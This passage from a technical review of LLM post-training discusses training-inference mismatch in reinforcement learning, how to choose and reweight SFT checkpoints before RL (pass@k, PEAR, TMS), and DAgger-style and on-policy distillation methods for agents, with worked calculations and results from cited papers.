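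*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8B model. Given the same text and weights, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer ranked a colon and a line break first. Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, are especially vulnerable to this mismatch. Yu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a tiny difference can send a token to different sub-networks in the two engines, which can make the results diverge much further.

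The mismatch can shift a behaviour even when the reward is indifferent to it. Suppose the trainer gives an agent a 60% chance of opening a file and a 40% chance of editing immediately, but the sampler gives each 50%. Both actions lead to equally good rollouts with an advantage of +1, meaning that they score one unit above the group's average. A correct update would leave the probabilities alone. For the logit of opening the file (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), the trainer's update is proportional to 0.4 whenever the agent opens the file and −0.6 whenever it edits. The expected update is

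$$0.5\times0.4+0.5\times(-0.6)=-0.1$$

RL therefore makes opening the file less likely, even though the reward does not favour this change. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes the general pattern and calls it drift. Drift pulls the trainer towards the sampler in states with above-average prospects and pushes it away in states with below-average prospects. The ten-point gap in the example is much larger than a typical one, but small errors can accumulate over many updates.

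To measure the mismatch, the developer records the probability that the sampler gave each token and has the trainer score the same tokens. Li and colleagues add a third measurement, because the trainer may have moved on since the sampler last received its weights. With $q$ for the sampler's probability, $p_{\text{old}}$ for the trainer's with the sampler's weights and $p_\theta$ for the trainer's with the current weights,

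$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}+\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of outdated weights, and the second is the numerical disagreement. The logs must contain the probabilities the sampler drew from, after any truncation of unlikely tokens. The trainer must also receive the original tokens, because retokenising the decoded text can produce a different sequence.

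The split matters because a correction that works for one source may fail for the other. Li and colleagues used a 0.6B model and arithmetic puzzles to test a method that subtracts the drift. With a sampler that stored its weights at low precision, accuracy after 40 steps was 46.5%, the same as in ordinary on-policy training. With a sampler that kept the initial weights throughout, accuracy was 12.2%.

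The average disagreement between the sampler and the trainer is a poor warning sign of collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces many collapses to large disagreements on a few tokens, or even one. The sampler could give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it about 0.01, although probabilities elsewhere in the same rollout differed by only about 0.001. A developer should therefore track the largest disagreements as well as the mean.

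The deciding test is to repeat the RL run with an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces such an engine, VeXact, and compares it with vLLM in two runs training a 30B mixture-of-experts model on mathematics. After step 280 of the vLLM run, training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and the score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a held-out score of 0.534.

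In a GRPO experiment with a 1.7B model, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps with vLLM but stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. The same contrast appeared with other random seeds and with a small Llama model. This is strong evidence that numerical differences alone can ruin a run. In one common set-up, the average KL estimates barely changed while reward fell, so a developer monitoring them would have missed the decline.

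The experiments measured reward and accuracy, not whether a particular behaviour survived. They show that mismatch can cause a broad collapse, but not that it can remove a single behaviour while reward keeps rising, as happened in the refill task. The drift calculation suggests that it could, so a developer who sees extreme disagreements should not rule out mismatch just because reward looks normal.

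### Capping and masking extreme ratios

The standard correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. In the file-opening example, the ratios are 1.2 for opening and 0.8 for editing, and the expected update becomes

$$0.5\times1.2\times0.4+0.5\times0.8\times(-0.6)=0$$

Weighting each token by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's removes the bias for the next action but does not correct how often the sampler reached the state. It can also make training unstable, because a token with a probability of 1% under the sampler and 40% under the trainer counts 40 times as much as usual. For one mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that a theoretical limit on the error was more than 20 times as high with the exact correction as with no correction.

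Developers therefore cap large ratios, or mask the affected tokens or whole rollouts to remove them from the update. In *P1-VL*, a report on models for physics problems, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that capping only delayed a training collapse, while masking rollouts with a high average ratio stabilised training. They attribute the collapse to train-inference mismatch. Masking may also remove rollouts that are harmful for other reasons, so recovery under masking is weaker evidence for that diagnosis than recovery with matched engines.

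Luo and colleagues use a geometric mean, which prevents long rollouts from exceeding the limit merely because they contain more tokens. It can also hide a single extreme token. In a rollout of 2,000 tokens, one ratio of 40 raises the geometric mean by only 0.2% if all the others are 1. In the VeXact experiments, the correction that came closest to the matched run capped individual tokens and also rejected whole rollouts with a large total mismatch.

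These filters can themselves make a behaviour rarer. Yu and colleagues show that the same disagreement in log-odds changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token than for a nearly certain one. Fixed limits therefore act mainly on choices the model is unsure about, which may include the first step of a fragile behaviour. A limit on the total mismatch also rejects long rollouts more often, and careful agents often produce longer ones. The developer can check for this by comparing the filter's rejection rates for rollouts with and without the behaviour.

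## Preparing the supervised stage for reinforcement learning

Developers commonly start RL from the SFT checkpoint with the highest score. That checkpoint can perform worse after RL than one that scored lower before it, and can even collapse during RL. Developers therefore need a better criterion than the SFT score for deciding when to stop SFT and what to train on.

### Repeated examples and the score after RL

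In the largest test of this, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on maths solutions from stronger reasoning models and then with GRPO on maths problems. One set of experiments varied the number of examples and the number of epochs (passes through the data). The other used one epoch and varied the choice of examples, using the shortest, the longest, a random sample or a mixture. The scores are averages over seven maths benchmarks.

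Repeating the data kept raising the SFT score after it had stopped helping RL. A 12B Mistral model's SFT score rose through four epochs, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. SFT raised a 4B Qwen3 model's score well above the base model's, but the score after RL fell as SFT continued. Another comparison, between 8B Llama models, was scored only on MATH-500, one of the seven benchmarks. The model trained on varied examples did 5% worse after SFT than the one trained on repeated examples, but about 6% better after RL.

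For the same amount of computation, training for two epochs on half the examples usually gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. Training only on short examples raised the model's SFT score quickly, because short solutions are closer to what it would write anyway, but the model often ended RL with a lower score than one trained on solutions of varied length.

Kang and colleagues suggest that too much SFT limits exploration. A model that solves each problem the same way every time gives GRPO little to compare. Their experiments do not isolate this mechanism. The published score for each recipe is also the best of several RL runs and checkpoints, which favours recipes with erratic results. A developer who does only one run may do worse.

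### Predicting the result before RL starts

Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is held-out loss, the SFT loss on examples kept out of training, which falls at first and rises again once the model starts to memorise. The other is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor's forecast and the score after RL, where 1 means the models were predicted in exactly the right order.

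| What varied | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and epochs | Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples and epochs | Mistral 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows omit held-out loss because it can't be used to compare models trained on different kinds of examples. Long solutions may be harder to predict than short ones, whatever the model has learned.

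The SFT score is a fair guide in these tests, but the alternatives are clearly better. Forecasting the final score is harder than ranking the models. Across Mistral models that varied in training epochs and examples, the SFT score explained 29% of the variation in final scores, pass@64 explained 57% and held-out loss explained 79%. The exact figures are uncertain because each comparison uses only 10 to 17 SFT models. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores were so similar.

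They recommend first discarding any model that has both a lower SFT score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64. A short RL trial is a less reliable way to choose, because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.

All of this predicts accuracy, which may be a poor guide to a particular behaviour. The three models that Hu and colleagues trained to use tools finished RL with similar accuracy but very different rates of tool use, so even perfect forecasts of accuracy would have been almost the same for all three. If the behaviour matters, the developer also has to measure how often it occurs in each candidate's own rollouts.

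### Why average loss can miss what RL needs

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to prefer a measure like pass@k. It argues that methods that improve a model by sampling from it depend on coverage, meaning how much probability the model gives to good answers. If $\pi^\star$ is a source of good answers and $\pi$ the model, one can measure a lack of coverage as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

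This is the share of good answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the source is. If the share is high, the model would need far more than $N$ samples to find many of the answers.

Suppose there are 100 questions, each with one correct answer. Checkpoint A gives the correct answer a probability of 10% on every question. Checkpoint B gives it 90% on 80 questions and 0.0015% on the other 20.

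| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Pass@1 | 10% | 72% |
| Pass@64 | 99.9% | 80% |
| Groups of eight with a correct answer, on the 20 hard questions | 57% | 0.01% |

A and B have the same average loss, and B's ordinary score is much better. But RL from A can learn from all 100 questions, while RL from B will almost never sample a correct answer to the 20 hard ones. RL from B can improve on those only if something it learns from the other 80 carries over.

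Average loss can also change without affecting anything of practical importance. If B's probability on the hard questions fell to one in ten billion, its loss would double to 4.7, but its pass@64 would still be 80%. The problem is worse for long answers, because small differences in wording add up over thousands of tokens. According to *The Coverage Principle*, coverage can improve faster than log loss as training data grows, because coverage does not depend on answer length in the same way.

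This is consistent with the good results for held-out loss. When only the number of epochs changes, rising loss on held-out examples probably means that more of their answers are becoming very unlikely under the model. This link is less certain when the training method also changes.

Held-out loss is also a poor indicator of damage to other abilities. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on maths and tracked its score on ARC-C, a set of science questions.

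| SFT step | Held-out loss | Maths accuracy | ARC-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 48.1% | 66.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 56.5% | 52.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 62.4% | 45.2% |

Khan and colleagues link the loss of general ability to the rise in held-out loss after step 1,000, but two thirds of the drop in the ARC-C score had already happened by then, while held-out loss was still improving. Stopping training when held-out loss was lowest would not have prevented most of the damage.

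### Stopping too early and too late

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, ran RL from three points in the same SFT run. They started with a 30B Qwen3 model that reasoned well in text but almost never used its Python tool. The SFT demonstrations came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that calls the tool often and in short steps.

SFT went through three phases. In the first, the student quickly learned to call the tool, but many calls were repetitive or useless, and its accuracy fell as more rollouts ran out of space. In the second, the calls began to supply useful intermediate results and accuracy rose. In the third, further training brought little improvement, and Cheng and colleagues think the student was copying incidental features of the teacher's work, such as its length.

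They then started RL from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed, while the run from epoch 8 did not. Epoch 16 had a higher pass@1 than epoch 8, so choosing between them by pass@1 would have led to a run that collapsed.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the first collapse to RL amplifying the faulty tool use the model had just learned. This explanation is incomplete, because a reward for correct answers should not in itself favour useless calls. Perhaps so many rollouts ran out of space that RL had few successes to learn from. Cheng and colleagues also found about five times as much train-inference mismatch (disagreement between the sampling and training software) for the epoch-16 checkpoint as for the epoch-8 one. They attribute the mismatch to overfitting to the teacher, and add that tool results, which the model did not write, make it more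 likely to produce extremely improbable tokens.

The mismatch makes that second explanation plausible but does not establish it. Repeating RL from epoch 16 with matched software would settle the question. In other runs from the same work, training collapsed when each batch of rollouts was used for four updates and stabilised when it was used for one, so a checkpoint that fails under one set of RL settings might succeed under another. The comparison of epochs also appears to use only one run per checkpoint.

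Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing a checkpoint by watching pass@k and rollout length. They settled on eight epochs for the 30B model and twelve for a 4B one. Kang and colleagues found that the benefit for RL ended after two epochs with Mistral, so the number of epochs that works for one model and dataset is a poor guide for another.

RL can undo some of the harm from SFT. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) measured performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, which differ from the training data. It peaked early in SFT and then declined, and neither training loss nor test loss showed when the peak occurred. RL mainly restored the lost performance rather than creating a fundamentally better ability. If SFT had been too short or too long, RL could not restore this performance.

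That matches the pattern in the tool-use runs. But when Murphy and Saenz tried to repair their clinical agent, they found that a task score can recover without the behaviour recovering.

### Weighting demonstrations by what the learner can continue

The other choice is what the model trains on. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEAR, which keeps the demonstrations but changes how much each token counts. A demonstration may begin with a step the model could take and continue in a way it never would. PEAR gives such a beginning less weight, because in RL the model will have to continue from that step itself.

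PEAR first compares the learner's probability for each token with the probability given by $\pi_\beta$, the policy that wrote the demonstrations:

$$\Delta_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\beta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

It then multiplies the ratios of all the tokens that come after token $t$, which gives the suffix weight

$$G_t=\gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\Delta_j$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Finally, it multiplies the ordinary SFT loss on token $t$ by $G_t$.

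A three-token demonstration shows the effect, with $\gamma$ set to 1 for simplicity.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the source | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability under the learner | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Suffix weight | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight with blocks of two tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight for the whole sequence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
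| Suffix weight with the published limits | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |

The learner assigns the first token nearly as much probability as the source does, but the token loses most of its weight because the learner would probably not continue with the second and third tokens. The second token has the lowest ratio but keeps half its weight because only the third token follows it.

A product of many ratios can become extremely large or small. One variant of PEAR divides the answer into blocks and gives every token in a block the same weight, calculated from the text after the block. A simpler variant gives the entire answer one weight, the product of all its ratios.

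PEAR also clips the logarithm of each ratio, to between −0.08 and 0.3 in the main experiments, so one improbable token can lower a weight by only about 8%. That is why the last row of the table is almost flat. The weights can still vary greatly over a long answer, because an average log ratio of −0.01 brings the weight to its lower limit within 1,000 tokens. A token's weight may therefore depend heavily on its position.

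### Results and ranking reversals

Zhang and colleagues compared 19 models trained on logic puzzles with different SFT methods and then with identical RL. RL changed their ranking considerably. The table shows some of the results for a 4B Qwen3 model, as the percentage of puzzles solved in one attempt.

| SFT method | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 10.0 | 42.5 |
| Likely tokens only, with loss $1-p$ | 37.5 | 42.5 |
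| Likely tokens only, with log loss | 33.8 | 58.8 |
| Unlikely tokens only, with loss $1-p$ | 32.5 | 38.8 |
| PEAR | 32.5 | 63.8 |

Standard SFT started 27.5 points behind the best method and finished level with it. The method that trained on likely tokens with log loss came second to PEAR here, but with a 1.7B model it finished at 10%, well behind standard SFT at 30%. The best alternative to standard SFT may therefore depend on the model. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of 80 puzzles and a standard error of about five points. Sampling of test questions alone could explain small changes in rank, but not the largest ones.

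PEAR's biggest gain on logic games came in a harder test, where RL and the final evaluation used a different collection of puzzles from SFT. The 1.7B model solved 13.1% of the puzzles after standard SFT and RL, and 38.3% after PEAR and RL. The 0.6B, 4B and 8B models gained between 4.7 and 10.3 points. On maths benchmarks, PEAR raised average accuracy after RL by four to six points for three of the four models.

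Average accuracy rose from 14% to 39% for the fourth model, a 1.5B model already distilled for reasoning. After standard SFT followed by RL, that model solved only 1% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, so much of the gain may come from avoiding the damage done by SFT.

When each token was weighted only by its own ratio, the 8B model reached 30% on maths after RL, compared with 36% for standard SFT and 41% for PEAR. This supports taking the rest of the answer into account. PEAR also worked without the source model's exact probabilities. When Qwen3-32B's probabilities replaced those of the 8B model that had written the demonstrations, the 1.7B student did about as well on a single attempt.

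The size of the benefit remains uncertain. An appendix lists two PEAR runs for the 1.7B model on the original puzzles, with no explanation of how they differ. One finished at 45% and the other at 22.5%, which is below standard SFT. Standard SFT with a light KL penalty for moving away from the base model finished at 42.75%, close to the better PEAR run. Blocks of eight tokens reached 68.75%, although over a long answer they produce nearly the same weights as single tokens. Variation between runs could explain part of that gap, and repeating each method several times would help show how much.

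### The disagreement over pass@k

Zhang and colleagues also report that pass@128 does not reliably predict how SFT methods rank after RL, which conflicts with Kang and colleagues' strong results for pass@64. For the 1.7B model, standard SFT had the lowest pass@128 (20%) but scored 30% after RL, while the method with the highest pass@128 (60%) scored 21.25%. Across the nine models with a published pass@128, the rank correlation between pass@128 and the final score is about −0.47.

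Some of those numbers cannot be right if they come from the same samples. Standard SFT has a pass@8 of 27.5% but a pass@128 of 20%, and extra attempts cannot lower the score. One PEAR run has the same problem. Without standard SFT and the two PEAR runs, the correlation among the remaining six methods is about +0.74. Six models are too few to show that pass@k is reliable, but the evidence against it depends heavily on the three excluded rows, two of which are suspect.

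There may still be a real difference between the two studies. Kang and colleagues varied the data and epochs but kept the ordinary SFT loss, while Zhang and colleagues changed the loss. Some losses may spread probability widely enough to produce more correct answers by chance without making good reasoning easier to reinforce. Pass@k is therefore safest for comparing checkpoints trained with the same loss. To compare different losses, a developer would do better to run RL from more than one candidate, if the budget allows.

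### Rewritten examples and the model's own outputs

Another approach is to replace the text of the demonstrations, most simply by showing the model a question and its solution and asking for a version in its own words. Wang and colleagues point out that the rewrite may be natural only for a model that can see the solution, whereas the learner will see only the question. Their rewriter's reward therefore depends on how probable the rewrite is given the question alone.

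A rewrite must also have the right answer and sound reasoning to earn any reward. If it fails this check when the training set is built, the original demonstration stays in. The method kept most of the benefit of SFT for a 3B Llama model, whose average maths score rose from 18.9 to 21.1 with rewritten data and to 21.8 with standard SFT. A 7B Mistral model did better with the rewrites than with the originals. Both models also lost less general ability when trained on rewrites, so rewriting looks useful when SFT is the last stage. The experiments do not test how well the models learn from later RL.

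Khan and colleagues propose TMS, which uses the model's own earlier outputs. The developer first runs ordinary SFT, saving ten checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint then answers every training question. Finally, a fresh copy of the original model trains on a mixture of the reference answers, which get a quarter of the weight, and the checkpoints' answers, which get the rest. This mixture gives the new copy several ways of answering each question, mostly in text close to its own.

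On maths, TMS and standard SFT had almost the same pass@1 (62.8% and 62.4%), but TMS had a higher pass@100 (74.0% compared with 66.0%). If pass@k is a good predictor, the TMS model should be the better start for RL. These figures do not test that prediction, because they compare TMS with RL as alternatives. TMS also needs no program to check answers, so the new copy trains on the checkpoints' mistakes too, which could matter for a behaviour that early checkpoints often get wrong.

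PEAR needs token probabilities from the source model or a similar one, rewriting needs a reliable check, and TMS needs a second SFT run and many sampled answers. Of the three methods, only PEAR has direct evidence here about performance after subsequent RL.

### Teaching something the learner does not yet do

All three methods favour text that suits the learner, which can be a disadvantage when the purpose of SFT is to teach something unfamiliar. Suppose an agent has to learn a procedure with four successive decisions, and it gives each one a tenth of the probability that the teacher does. Without clipping, PEAR would weight the decisions at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the agent would learn the last decision long before the first. The weights on the earlier decisions would rise as the later ones became more likely, but a single epoch might be too short for the agent to learn them all.

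With the published limits, the weights would be 0.79, 0.85, 0.92 and 1. The new procedure would keep most of its weight, but only because clipping would remove most of the correction. Zhang and colleagues consider the risk that PEAR suppresses useful but unlikely text, and find that PEAR models use words such as "wait" and "alternatively" about as often as SFT models. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the students were Qwen3 models, like the source, and counting common words does not test whether a student can learn an unfamiliar procedure.

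In Kang and colleagues' experiments, short examples suited the model and raised its score quickly, but often prepared it less well for RL. Rewriting examples could have a similar effect if it removes difficult steps along with unfamiliar wording. A developer can reduce this risk by leaving the important decisions unchanged, or by exempting them from down-weighting. Training one copy of the model with the exemption and one without would show whether the exemption makes the behaviour more common in the model's own rollouts.

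It may be better to find demonstrations that make the new behaviour easier to learn. Cheng and colleagues compared two teachers that both scored 99.2% on the same competition problems. GPT-OSS-120B used many short pieces of code, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote fewer, longer programs. Their students differed in ways that teacher accuracy alone would not have predicted. A 4B student of GPT-OSS-120B made an average of 29.3 tool calls. A student of MiniMax-M2.7 made 1.2, was less accurate, and wrote answers almost twice as long.

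They also chose problems on which the teacher did much better with the tool than without it. The 4B student's accuracy on one competition set was 75.0% with these problems, compared with 69.6% with randomly chosen ones. The examples still contained unfamiliar behaviour, but they showed how it helped solve the problems.

Training only on these tool-use examples created a new mismatch. Without access to Python, the student still wrote code, invented the results, and reasoned from them as if they were real. Its accuracy without the tool on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult maths problems, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Mixing in text-only examples raised it to 49.0%. RL then used each problem in two forms, with and without the tool, and the finished 4B model reached 58.5% without it.

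## Correcting the model on the states it reaches itself

Reweighting or rewriting demonstrations may make them suit the learner better, but their contexts stay fixed while the learner's own contexts change as it trains. Two families of methods train the learner on the contexts it reaches itself. In the first, an expert acts in those contexts or supplies the action it would have taken. In the second, on-policy distillation, the learner writes the whole rollout and a teacher scores each token.

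### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, who also derived the linear error bound. Each round $i$ has four steps.

1. Run a mixture of the expert $\pi^\star$ and the current learner $\pi_i$, in which the expert chooses each action with probability $\beta_i$:

$$\mu_i = \beta_i\,\pi^\star + (1-\beta_i)\,\pi_i$$

2. Ask the expert what it would do in every state reached, whoever acted there.
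3. Add these states and labels to those from earlier rounds.
4. Train the learner on the whole collection, lower $\beta_i$ and start again.

In the file-checking example, the expert labels the state after the student's failed searches with the action of opening the settings file. If the student edits the file without checking it first, the expert also labels the resulting state. The dataset then contains both the skipped check and the repair, which the expert's flawless demonstrations never included.

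With language agents, the environment often executes only the student's action, not the action the expert gave as a label, so the final tests can't show whether the expert's action would have worked. The versions for language agents handle this problem in different ways, mainly by changing when the expert takes control.

### Letting the expert finish the task

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, the student starts a coding task and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert sees the student's history, reformatted for the expert's tools, with no indication that another model wrote it. Because the expert finishes the task, unit tests can be used to decide whether to keep the trajectory. A filter also removes trajectories in which the agent takes the same action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a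 row. The student then trains only on the expert's turns.

In the larger experiment, the student was a 32B Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already imitated 2,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert trajectories | 36.0% |
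| 961 corrected and 961 full trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 full trajectories | 40.0% |
| Corrected and full, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Corrected and full, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

Training on the mixtures worked better than training on the larger set of full trajectories. The evidence is moderate, because each score has a standard error of about two points. The comparison with outside work is also uncertain, because a public model trained on about 5,000 full expert trajectories scored 36.4% when the researchers re-ran it, while its developers reported 40.2%.

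Training on the student's turns as well as the expert's removed nearly all the benefit for the 32B model, even though every trajectory had passed the tests. It made no difference for a 7B student. The 32B result shows that a successful outcome does not make the student's earlier steps good examples. It does not guarantee that the expert's steps are good either. The repetition filter removed fewer than 4% of the 32B trajectories, yet it added 3.6 points.

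The researchers also converted the histories of expert and student models to numerical embeddings and measured the distance between them. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. The contexts therefore differ more over time, but the distance doesn't measure how much harm this does. The growth after turn 30 also reveals a gap in the method. These coding tasks can take 80 turns, but no takeover happened after turn 30, so late contexts always contained a long stretch of the expert's work.

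### Taking turns

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* stays closer to the original algorithm. On each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher supplies a label either way. The teacher becomes less likely to be chosen as training proceeds. In a second version, the student handles the first part of the task and the teacher finishes it.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4B and 8B parameters, and the teacher was a 30B Qwen3-Coder model. The table shows the percentage of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

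| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on successful teacher trajectories | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher take turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

GRPO used only 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, so its low scores are not a fair test of RL. Taking turns beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for one student and 3.6 for the other. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so neither gap is decisive alone, but finding the same pattern in both students adds some support.

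Turn-taking was already ahead after 3,000 training samples, when the 4B student solved 20% of a 100-task subset with it and 13% with on-policy distillation. The paper attributes this to a weak student soon getting stuck when it works alone, which leaves the teacher to label or score states from which there is little to learn. The teacher's turns bring the episode back to productive states and so improve reachability during training.

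The paper also reports that loops caused 44.3% of the distilled 4B agent's failures to submit, compared with 22.7% after turn-taking. But these agents failed to submit on only 1.5% and 2.1% of tasks, or about seven and ten episodes, so the difference is between roughly three loops and two.

### Correcting only the first error

Another approach needs much less text from the teacher. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the student attempt the whole task first. If its answer is wrong, the teacher reads the full trajectory, finds the first wrong step and replaces it. The student continues from there, and the teacher steps in again if necessary. The corrected trajectory enters the training set only if the student then solves the task. One correction was usually enough and took about 800 tokens for a maths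 problem or 1,300 for a search question.

The method shares its name, SCoRe, with Kumar and colleagues' RL method for self-correction. A 7B Qwen2.5 student learned from a 72B teacher. The figures below are averages over eight maths and question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student, after imitating full teacher trajectories | 43.0 |
| Student, after SFT with first-error corrections | 46.1 |
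| Student, after further RL from just before the errors | 52.3 |
| Teacher | 51.1 |

The corrections account for 3.1 points of the gain, and RL accounts for the rest. The distinction also matters on harder search tasks, where an 8B student scored 24.2 with on-policy distillation. With the full method, it scored 25.4 before RL and 30.5 after.

In a corrected trajectory, the teacher's step replaces the student's mistake, and the prompt instructs the teacher not to write as if it were correcting anything. The student can therefore learn to avoid the error, but the trajectory contains no example of noticing an error and recovering from it. In the two-condition model, this should lower the error rate $\varepsilon$ without raising the recovery rate $r$ much. DAgger and expert takeovers leave the bad steps in the context, so they can also teach recovery.

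Lyu and colleagues give a linear error bound for their method, but the proof assumes that the student has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself. Experiments are needed to check whether the corrections achieve that.

### Artificial mistakes and real ones

All these methods require running the student, which can be slow. Inserting mistakes into good demonstrations would be faster, and *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it works equally well. The student is a 0.6B search model that selects passages and writes no text. At each step it receives the question and the passages found so far, then retrieves another. A wrong passage stays in its context for the rest of the search.

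During ordinary training, the model saw only correct passages in its context. On questions that need four passages, 70% of the contexts it reached at the third step already contained a wrong one. Across all questions, it found a missing passage in 20.8% of the contexts containing wrong passages. When the researchers deleted the wrong passages from those same contexts, the rate rose to 32.1%, so the wrong passages were making it harder for the model to find the missing ones.

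They then kept half the training contexts free of mistakes and varied the other half. The score is the percentage of 1,000 test questions for which the model's top five passages included all the necessary ones.

| Other half of the training contexts | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct passages only | 44.6 |
| Artificial mistakes, inserted once | 47.9 |
| Artificial mistakes, new ones every epoch | 47.1 |
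| Real mistakes, collected once | 48.4 |
| Real mistakes, collected once and resampled every epoch | 47.0 |
| Real mistakes, collected from the current model every epoch | 50.5 |

Artificial mistakes gave slightly more than half of the full benefit, and real mistakes collected once were barely better. Rerunning the current model every epoch gave the best result, which suggests that contexts become less useful as the model changes.

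Each row is a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Five other runs of the best method averaged 49.3, so the 50.5 was probably lucky, and collecting new mistakes may add closer to one point than two on these questions. The benefit was larger on a set with longer chains of passages. The score there, now counting the top ten passages, was 22.3 with correct passages only, 22.7 with mistakes collected once and 28.0 with mistakes collected every epoch. The comparison with artificial mistakes covers only the shorter questions.

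The artificial mistakes were also unusually realistic, because they came from passages that the untrained model ranked highly and their number matched the number in real rollouts. A developer who invents mistakes without looking at any rollouts would probably do worse. Qiu and colleagues could also take their labels from the dataset, which lists the passages each question needs. There is no such list for an agent halfway through a task in a damaged codebase, so a teacher has to supply the labels.

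### On-policy distillation, one token at a time

On-policy distillation trains on the student's text alone. The objective is to minimise the reverse KL at every position in the student's rollouts, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from an AI company, describes a simple way to do this with existing RL software. The student generates a rollout, and the teacher reads it in one pass to compute the probability of each token. The advantage of a token is then

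$$A_t = \log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

so training encourages tokens that the teacher finds more probable than the student does.

Suppose the agent has seen the fragment of the settings file, and its next token decides whether it opens the file or edits immediately. The student opens the file with probability 0.4 and edits with probability 0.6, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the student edits, the advantage is $\log(0.1/0.6)$, or about −1.79. If it opens the file, the advantage is $\log(0.9/0.4)$, or about +0.81. The reverse KL at this position is $0.6\times1.79-0.4\times0.81$, or 0.75.

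The signal becomes very weak when the student almost never takes the wanted action. With $p$ for the student's probability of opening the file and $q$ for the teacher's, the average push on the logit for opening is

$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{p}-\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

In the example, this push is 0.62, but it would be only 0.009 if the student opened the file with probability 0.001 instead. Supervised training on the teacher's action in the same state gives an average push of $q-p$, which is 0.50 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. DAgger's labels can therefore teach the student an action that it would take a very long time to learn through on-policy distillation.

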